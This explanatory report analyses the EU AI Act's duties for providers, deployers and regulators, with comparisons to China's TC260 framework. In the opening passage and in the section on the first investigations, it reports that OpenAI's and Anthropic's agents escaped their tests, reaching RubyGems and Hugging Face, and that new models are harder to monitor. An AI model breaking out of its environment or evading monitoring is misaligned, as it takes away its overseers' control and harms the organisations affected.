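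*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about that incident but did not report an earlier escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the May escape.

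Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market, achieves little when the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit would rather have regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made by signing the code of practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He would perhaps also have them restrict models' internet access until the safety problems are solved.

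The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 providers in August, by Zhang Ying's count. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

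In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies while preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then not have to treat the tests themselves as unlawful, but it would have to show that the duty to assess risk applied while the models were in the laboratory.

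## What must companies that offer AI systems do?

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU is responsible for the whole system, even if another firm trained the model inside it. The AI Act requires this provider to set up internal processes, show before the sale that the system meets the requirements, and monitor it afterwards. Many companies that offer other AI systems only have to add a notice or a hidden mark.

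Suppose a company with forty employees builds CV-ranking software on another developer's language model and wants to launch it in early 2028. By then, the duties for listed high-risk uses such as CV-sorting will apply.

### The quality system and the technical file

Article 16 of the amended AI Act gives providers twelve duties, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The broadest duty is to run a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures. These must cover thirteen subjects, including how the company controls design changes, how often it tests, how it manages data and which managers are accountable for what.

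If an engineer wants to retrain the ranking model on last year's applications, the procedures should state who approves the change, which tests the new version must pass and who records the results. Anthropic's confusion over who was responsible for its data filters showed why this is worth writing down.

The provider must also keep the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires before the sale, for ten years after the launch. It may delete the system's automatic logs after six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires keeping them longer. An applicant who sues a year after a rejection might therefore obtain the documentation of how the software should behave but find that the log of what it did has been deleted.

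An earlier launch would spare the company most of this work. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarifies that the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the company sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers until it changes the design significantly. The rule protects companies' existing investments but also gives them a reason to launch early and delay major improvements.

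### Who checks the system?

The provider can carry out the conformity assessment in one of two ways. Under internal control, it checks its own quality system and technical file, and whether it designed and monitors the product as the file describes. Under the other procedure, a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do such checks, examines the quality system and the file. It then issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a listed use.

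| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exams | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
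| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names |

The CV company therefore assesses itself. So does a company whose software helps officials examine asylum claims, although a mistake there could send someone back to danger. A company that sells emotion recognition for a permitted use must bring in a notified body until the standards are finished, a difference that the severity of the possible harm can't explain.

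Self-assessment is quick and doesn't depend on how many notified bodies exist. But the company judges its own system, and it loses sales if the system fails. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new statute, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence of how well self-assessment works until companies have sold self-assessed systems for some time.

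Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment clarified that a manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains high-risk AI, but only if it also follows standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the system keeps learning after the sale, changes that the provider described in the original file don't count as substantial. The CV company could describe in that file how its software will adjust to new job applications within stated error rates. If it later offered the software for choosing whom to promote, it would probably need a new assessment.

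### Signing, marking and registering

Once the system has passed, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system meets the requirements. It adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. For software, this can be a digital mark that users reach through the interface. The provider then registers itself and the system in the EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and those for policing and migration go into a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

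A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exception for listed uses without significant risk must still register its system. In 2026, the European Union deleted two items from the registration entry, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. A journalist can still find out that a company used the exception, but only authorities can demand the full reasoning. The deletion weakens one of the few outside checks on companies that classify their own products too leniently.

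If the CV company were based in Canada, it would need an authorised representative in the EU to hold the documents for the authorities. A representative who has reason to think the company is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. An importer must check that the assessment, file and marking exist, and a distributor must check the marking and accompanying papers. Neither has to test the software, so both could miss a false declaration.

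### After the sale

The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a voluntary template. That deadline is three months before the duties begin for companies with listed uses.

Monitoring is harder for hiring software than for a machine that visibly breaks. The company can learn from employers how well the people they hired performed, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. It can at least compare rejection rates between groups. Comparing them by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data, which Article 4a lets the company use only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The company must then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

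A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, customers. Withdrawal stops new sales, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. For software on the provider's own servers, a recall may only require switching it off.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

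| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people in several member states | 2 days |

These deadlines are the latest allowed, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the harm or, in the case of a death, as soon as it suspects this. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Engineers may want to repair the fault immediately, so the company should save a copy of the faulty version.

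The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Discrimination is the hardest kind of harm to catch this way, because a single unfair rejection looks like any other rejection. If researchers show that the CV software ranks applicants with foreign names lower in five countries, the company may have only two days to report it. But if neither the company nor anyone else had looked for the bias, the deadline would never have begun to run. The duty to monitor is meant to stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking, so the monitoring plan matters more for this product than the deadline does.

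Makers of medical devices already report injuries under other EU law, so under the AI Act they report only breaches of fundamental rights. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, incident reporting starts on the same dates as the other duties for high-risk systems.

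### When a notice is enough

A company that sells a customer-service chatbot for online shops normally has far less to do. Under Article 50, it must design the chatbot so that people learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the system generates text, images, sound or video, the company must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. A spelling corrector is exempt from marking because it only assists with ordinary editing. These companies need no technical file, conformity assessment, CE marking or entry in the database.

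These duties already apply, unlike those for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice explains how to mark content. Following it doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### Becoming a provider without building anything

Article 25 turns a customer, distributor or importer into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

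- **Rebranding:** a staffing agency sells the CV software under its own name. The two companies may agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** a customer retrains the software on its own hiring records in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee, and the result is still high-risk.
- **Repurposing:** an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank every job applicant, although its maker never offered it for that.

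Repurposing is probably the easiest to do by accident. A personnel manager who connects a chatbot to the company's inbox may think they are only using software, but the employer could now have to set up a quality system, keep a technical file and complete a conformity assessment. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes in a few CVs one afternoon has changed the system's purpose. In either case, having written no code does not exempt the employer from these duties.

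The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. In 2026 the European Union specified that this help includes enough documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing. An original provider that refuses can now be fined. It may still protect its trade secrets, so the two sides are likely to argue about how much the new provider needs to see.

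The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all the duties and no help from the original provider. This is fair to a chatbot maker that never wanted its product used in recruitment, but it makes the party least able to test the system responsible for it. The sensible response for an employer is to buy a product made for hiring.

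The CV company has a stronger position because it deals openly with its model supplier from the start. Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The company might ask for the model's error rates in each language and for notice before the developer replaces the model. The Act doesn't give a firm of forty people much bargaining power against a large developer, although the new fines apply here too. People who publish free and open-source tools don't have to sign such agreements, unless they publish a general-purpose model.

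### What China asks of service providers

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework has ten voluntary guidelines for companies that provide AI services. Most of them concern the running service and its users, whereas the EU's high-risk rules concentrate on what companies must prove before a sale.

A provider should publish what its service can and can't do and whom it is for, and make sure users understand how accurate it is. It should prepare a way to explain decisions that significantly affect people. It should also review the developer's statement of responsibility, so that someone can trace the chain of responsibility back through every model involved. If a travel agent's assistant runs on a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the chain has three links. TC260 asks the provider only to review these statements, whereas a European provider can demand information and access.

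The provider should monitor risks in real time and keep a minimum set of functions working during a fault or an attack. For example, a bank's AI assistant under attack might stop giving advice but still let customers block a stolen card. The provider should promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities. This is broader than the EU's duty, since a vulnerability may not have harmed anyone yet. The provider's contracts should let it end the service early for customers who misuse the service.

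Binding Chinese rules address many of the same issues for services that generate content for the public. Most of these rules are in the Interim Measures of 2023.

| TC260's guideline | Binding Chinese rule | Nearest EU duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Publish limits and intended users | The Interim Measures require providers to state whom and what the service is for | Instructions for use |
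| Trace responsibility to the developer | The Interim Measures require foundation models from lawful sources | Written agreement with suppliers |
| Keep minimum functions running | The Interim Measures require a safe, stable and continuous service | Robustness and cybersecurity |
| Report incidents | Cybersecurity rules require reports of the more serious incidents, within four hours for most operators | Reports within 2 to 15 days |
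| Stop service to abusers | The Interim Measures require providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and report them | No direct equivalent |

The Chinese deadline is much shorter, but it applies only to cybersecurity incidents. These would not include a hiring tool that treated women unfairly, which could well be a serious incident in the EU. The duty to report users also gives Chinese providers a policing role, which covers speech that Chinese law forbids as well as fraud and hacking.

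China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, make providers do more of the labelling than Article 50 does. The provider must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and a visible label on generated content that could confuse the public. In the EU, the provider adds the hidden mark, but the deployer must visibly label deepfakes. In China, a provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

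### What compliance costs

When the Commission published the draft law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value.

These figures leave out the quality management system. A supporting study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year. The quality system could cost the CV company more than the product. A manufacturer of medical devices already has such a system and can add the AI procedures to it, and a company with ten AI products can spread the cost over all of them. The burden is therefore heaviest for a small firm with a single product and no history in a regulated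 industry.

The Commission's estimates also predate the final text, the standards, and companies' routine use of general-purpose models to build products. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators acknowledged that the late standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". However, some of the spending isn't an extra cost of the law, because a careful company would test its software anyway. The estimates also don't subtract the value of the harm that compliance prevents.

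The European Union has widened the relief it gives smaller firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-caps, a new category, have fewer than 750. Both must also meet financial limits. Both groups can use a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. Their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover; for a large company, it is the higher of the two. Notified bodies must also charge small and medium-sized enterprises lower fees, but this won't help the CV company because it assesses itself.

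The most valuable relief is probably being allowed to simplify the quality system, which is the largest cost. The 2024 law offered this only to firms with fewer than ten employees, and the amendment extends it to small and medium-sized firms. They may simplify only certain elements, which the Commission still has to specify in guidelines, and they must provide the same level of protection. Small mid-caps don't qualify, and neither does a start-up with a partner or linked company, as EU law defines these terms. The CV company could therefore lose the relief if a large investor bought a quarter of its shares.

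## What must organisations and individuals who use AI do?

Customers who buy CV-ranking software decide whom to hire, not the company that sells it, so the AI Act gives these customers, called deployers, duties of their own. The Act places no duties on people who use AI privately, and it gives people rights when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

One person can be in all three positions in a day. A nurse follows a triage model's advice at work, where the hospital is the deployer. In the evening she, as a private user, asks a chatbot about a rash. Then she applies for a mortgage, and the bank's software scores her.

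The hospital has duties because it chooses the software and how many staff supervise it, and because any mistakes harm its patients. When the nurse uses a chatbot at home, she mostly risks her own health and privacy, and an inspector could hardly check her use without invading that privacy. When she applies for a mortgage, she has no control over the software used. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect.

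The exemption covers only "personal non-professional activity", so a freelance translator who uses AI for clients is a deployer. The exemption also limits the new ban on sexual deepfakes, because in the amended text from Osborne Clarke the ban on using such systems applies to deployers. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour for private reasons doesn't seem to breach the AI Act, though they may well commit a crime under national law. The app's maker can still be in breach of the Act.

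### What Article 26 asks of deployers

Suppose a supermarket chain and a city council both buy the CV-ranking software in 2028. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what both must do.

If existing staff can apply for the posts, the employer must tell them and their representatives about the software before using it. National law or a collective agreement may give workers stronger protection. The employer must also tell all applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

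The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. For example, a junior recruiter has little authority if they have to ask the manager who bought the software before changing a shortlist. If the employer controls the data that go into the system, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A council that entered only online applications and left out paper ones could fail to meet this requirement.

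The employer must monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

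Police forces have stricter duties when they use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They must also report on their use of these systems every year.

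### Who must assess the effect on rights?

Before it first uses the software, the council must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, but the supermarket doesn't have to. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure.

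The council would describe where the ranking fits into its hiring process, and how long and how often it plans to use the software. It would then identify who is likely to be affected, perhaps people returning to work after caring for a relative, and how the software could harm them. Finally, it would explain who supervises the software and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

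The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval. The council may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the provider, but a provider can't know how much time the council's recruiters have or who applies for its jobs. In 2026 the European Union reduced duplication further by letting deployers refer to, or include parts of, the impact assessment they already make under data protection law.

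Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a council, but not a shop, to assess how its use of AI in hiring affects fundamental rights, even though a rejected applicant loses a job either way. One justification is that people often can't choose another public authority, whereas they can apply to another shop. This reasoning fits welfare benefits better than hiring. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum for public bodies, so member states may require a more rigorous assessment. Member states have less freedom to add to providers' duties, which the Act harmonises fully so that companies can sell the same product across the EU.

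### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers and deployers to address AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The article covers every organisation that uses AI at work, including a bakery whose owner writes advertisements with a chatbot.

The original law told companies to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as far as they could. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An earlier draft of the amendment, published by the Council of the EU, would have placed the duty on the Commission and the member states instead. Its drafters argued that a single rule couldn't suit every company and burdened small firms. The final law leaves the duty with companies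 but requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

For the bakery, a short conversation about invented facts and customers' data might now be enough. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires the people who oversee them to be competent. The Act's definition of literacy also covers people affected by AI, but companies only have to train their staff and others who operate AI for them.

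### What can a rejected applicant do?

A rejected applicant can ask the council to explain its decision once she knows that it used AI. *Article 86*, as reproduced online by RGPD, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

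The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation, and its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. For example, a council that uses AI in recruitment might tell a job applicant that the software placed her 212th of 240, mainly because of a four-year gap in her employment, and that recruiters read only the first fifty applications. She could then argue that the gap was maternity leave. "We use AI to support our recruiters" would tell her almost nothing. The council can give the more useful answer only if the software shows which factors mattered.

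AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act to have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an older right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The older right broadly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 adds most where a person decides with AI's help, which is how employers are likely to describe their hiring. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes exceptions for systems that help run infrastructure such as roads and water supplies, and for cases where EU or national law restricts the right.

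It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority. According to Steptoe, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may do so. A trade union could therefore report a pattern across hundreds of rejections that no single applicant could see. Neither an explanation nor a complaint overturns the council's decision, so to overturn it she would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

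### China's guidelines for key sectors

Version 1.0 of the Chinese framework contains nine voluntary guidelines for users in key sectors. According to TC260, these sectors include government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. The later versions, which follow a system's life cycle, no longer list guidelines by type of user.

A water company that wants AI to control its pumps would first assess the long-term effects and grade the risk. Once the system is running, the company should regularly audit its safety, reliability and controllability. It should also limit access to data, keep backups, and protect accounts with strong passwords and a second login step. People should authorise what the AI does and stay in control of it.

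One guideline goes further than Article 26. Under it, users should record each time staff reject an AI decision, analyse why the staff and the AI disagreed, and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident.

| Task | Deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | Users in key sectors in China (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Impact assessment, mainly for public bodies | Assess long-term effects and grade the risk |
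| Supervision | Assign competent people with authority | Keep AI under human authorisation and control |
| Checks | Monitor according to the instructions | Audit regularly |
| Records | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Record and analyse rejected AI decisions |
| Failure | Suspend use and report | Switch quickly to manual methods |
| People affected | Tell them about the system; explain decisions on request | No equivalent in these guidelines |

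A record of rejections is useful only if somebody checks whether the rejections were right. Suppose the engineers reject 60 of the pump controller's 1,000 recommendations. If 50 of those rejections were right, the controller needs improving, but if only 10 were, the engineers may need better training or a clearer display. The company should also check a sample of the recommendations the engineers accepted, since the record doesn't show errors that nobody noticed.

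China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, and refuse decisions made by automated means alone, so the last row of the table doesn't mean that they have no rights. TC260 also calls for a system to handle public complaints about AI risks.

China's internet regulator has issued separate guidance for government offices, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The guidelines encourage offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warn them not to adopt models carelessly. They also say that lower levels of government should use the same systems as those above them. A small town then doesn't have to assess a model alone, but a flaw in a shared model could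 affect every office that uses it.

### Advice for private users

TC260 advises general users to choose products from reputable providers, read the terms before they start, and keep their expectations of AI's judgement realistic. It also advises them to avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, find out how a product handles their data, and watch for cyberattacks. They should also consider how a product may affect minors and prevent addiction and excessive use.

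The advice on sensitive information is the easiest to follow. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord can leave out the names and address and add them afterwards. The advice to read the terms is less realistic, since few people read long contracts for free apps, and those who do can rarely change them. A parent can limit how long a child talks to a chatbot, but only the provider can stop designing it to prolong the conversation. TC260 does ask providers to prevent harm to users' mental and physical health.

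### How well do people supervise AI?

Article 26 depends on competent supervisors, and experience helps them resist an AI system's errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category for 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The researchers planted the errors, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in a clinic.

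Supervision may also become harder the longer people rely on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, it suggests that following TC260's advice to be able to return to manual work requires regular practice as well as a written plan.

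People can catch a machine's mistakes in the right conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in the United States who screened calls about possible child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call itself, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit the case.

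This supports the reply that duties on users work only if providers design systems that help users carry them out. For example, hiring software can show the application before the ranking, so that the recruiter forms an opinion first, and then give the reasons for the ranking. The law makes deployers depend on providers, because they must follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures it indicates and keep the logs the provider designed the system to record. TC260 asks providers to help users supervise AI, but through consent forms and service agreements, which are a poor substitute for a clear interface and a working stop button.

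If the supermarket expects each recruiter to check 400 rankings a day, they have little more than a minute for each, however well the system is designed. Only the employer can change that workload, so it makes sense for the law to put duties on the employer as well as the system's developer. An employer could also test its supervisors by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong, much as airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans to test screeners. It would have to remove these errors before they affected a real applicant. Article 26 doesn't require such a test, but the results would show more about the quality of supervision than a training certificate does.

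## What must regulators do, and who else takes part?

If an employer never checks its hiring software, rejected applicants are unlikely to find out why they were rejected. The duties on companies therefore depend on outside supervision. Regulators' main tasks are to update the risk tiers, explain the rules, inspect companies, investigate incidents, punish breaches and run sandboxes, where companies test new AI under supervision.

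| Task | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Update the tiers | The European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year | TC260 revises its framework every year; sector regulators adapt the grading to their industries |
| Issue guidance | The Commission, mainly through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration and TC260 |
| Inspect and investigate | National authorities for AI systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models | The Cyberspace Administration and sector ministries |
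| Punish | National authorities for AI systems; the Commission for general-purpose models | The Cyberspace Administration and sector ministries, under binding laws |
| Run sandboxes | Member states, by August 2027 | TC260 recommends them |

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe toys and kettles from sale, carry out most inspections in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. An inspector who suspects that CV-ranking software treats women unfairly could therefore examine the training data instead of relying on the provider's summary. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for the EU's own institutions.

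Each country must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies that check some products before sale, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of national authorities. At EU level, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to suspected systemic risks from general-purpose models.

In China, enforcement and standard-setting are more closely linked. Sheehan and Singer call the Cyberspace Administration the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It enforces many of the binding rules and guides TC260, which writes the standards. This helps recommendations become binding rules quickly, as happened with labels on AI-generated content. But a company that objects to a draft standard may have to argue with the regulator that will later inspect it. Other ministries supervise AI in their own fields.

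Guidance probably reaches more companies than inspections will. The European Commission has published guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as AI, and it runs a service desk for questions. In November 2026 it also published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), councils and other deployers that must carry out this assessment will have to use the final version, and the Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.

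Taiwan's sector regulators have a wider set of tools. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' framework, they can require approval before use or an audit by a recognised third party, and they can ban an application if current technology can't control the danger. For high-risk uses, they must also make clear who is liable and set up remedies, compensation or insurance. The AI Act has no such insurance rule, so a patient harmed by a triage model in the EU would have to claim damages under other law.

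### Powers over general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU AI supervision enters the stage of real enforcement"), sets out:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, and obtain access to it if necessary
- order the provider to take corrective measures, which can include withdrawing the model
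- impose a fine

The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies, if the documents don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can evaluate a model before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

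Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that does this work had 36 people when the powers took effect. It had more than 30 providers to question that August, so it had little more than one person for each.

### The fines

Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act set maximum fines, each as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
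|---|---|
| Selling or using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties for AI systems, including transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information about AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure normally applies, but smaller firms that breach the rules on AI systems face the lower one. A model developer with yearly sales of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion for breaching its duties, while a hiring-software company with yearly sales of €5 million could pay at most €150,000 for breaching the rules on high-risk systems.

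Whether a fine deters anyone also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the large developer thinks that chance is one in twenty, its expected fine is at most €60 million, which may be less than it would earn by launching a month early. At one in five, it is at most €240 million. Hiring more investigators could therefore deter as much as raising the maximum fine.

TC260's framework carries no penalties, and China's Interim Measures for generative AI rely mostly on penalties in other laws. The Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. Regulators can also order a company to suspend its service.

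### The first investigations

In December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations into break-ins that summer by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. These investigations will probably be the first test of its new powers. Stanciuc reports that in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

According to Uuk, the Commission has asked for details of the breaches and of how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It also wants to know about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

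The companies under suspicion supply these answers themselves. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, 高 reports. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare, such as their computation use and their models' test scores.

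Verification seems the more urgent of these demands. Investigators who rely on a company's own logs can find only what the company recorded. The Commission also has good reason to gather strong evidence before imposing a fine, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory, and losing in court would weaken later cases.

### How many countries are ready?

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had named one of the two or had only announced or proposed their choices, and six had named neither. All 27 had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, which can demand a company's documents on high-risk AI when they need them for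 their work.

An authority that exists in law may still not be ready to act. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 gives the main role to the Danish Agency for Digital Government. But a year later, the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The earlier law may not have covered the rules that took effect that month.

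The Commission's own list was shorter, with contact points for eight countries in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). A version from April marked three of the eight as awaiting final adoption. The number has probably grown, since Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* now describes one for Germany, which was missing from that list. Even so, only about a third of member states had named both authorities by mid-2026, and fewer may have had staff ready to carry out inspections.

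The first bans have applied since February 2025. If an employer in a country without an authority uses software to read a shop worker's emotions, no AI regulator there can enforce her right against it. The Commission can start legal proceedings against a government that missed the deadline, but these can take years.

Countries also organise supervision differently. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 72 supervisory bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including some not yet on the Commission's lists. About two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecoms and data protection. Ireland has given market surveillance to fifteen bodies, while Cyprus has given everything to one commissioner.

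A financial regulator knows how banks lend, which helps it judge credit-scoring software. But if fifteen sector regulators each need someone who can interpret a model's test results, a small country may struggle to find enough people. It could leave decisions with those regulators but have them share one technical team.

### How a sandbox works

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company that enters a sandbox agrees a plan with the authority for developing and testing its system over a limited period. The authority points out risks and explains what the law requires. When the trial ends, the authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

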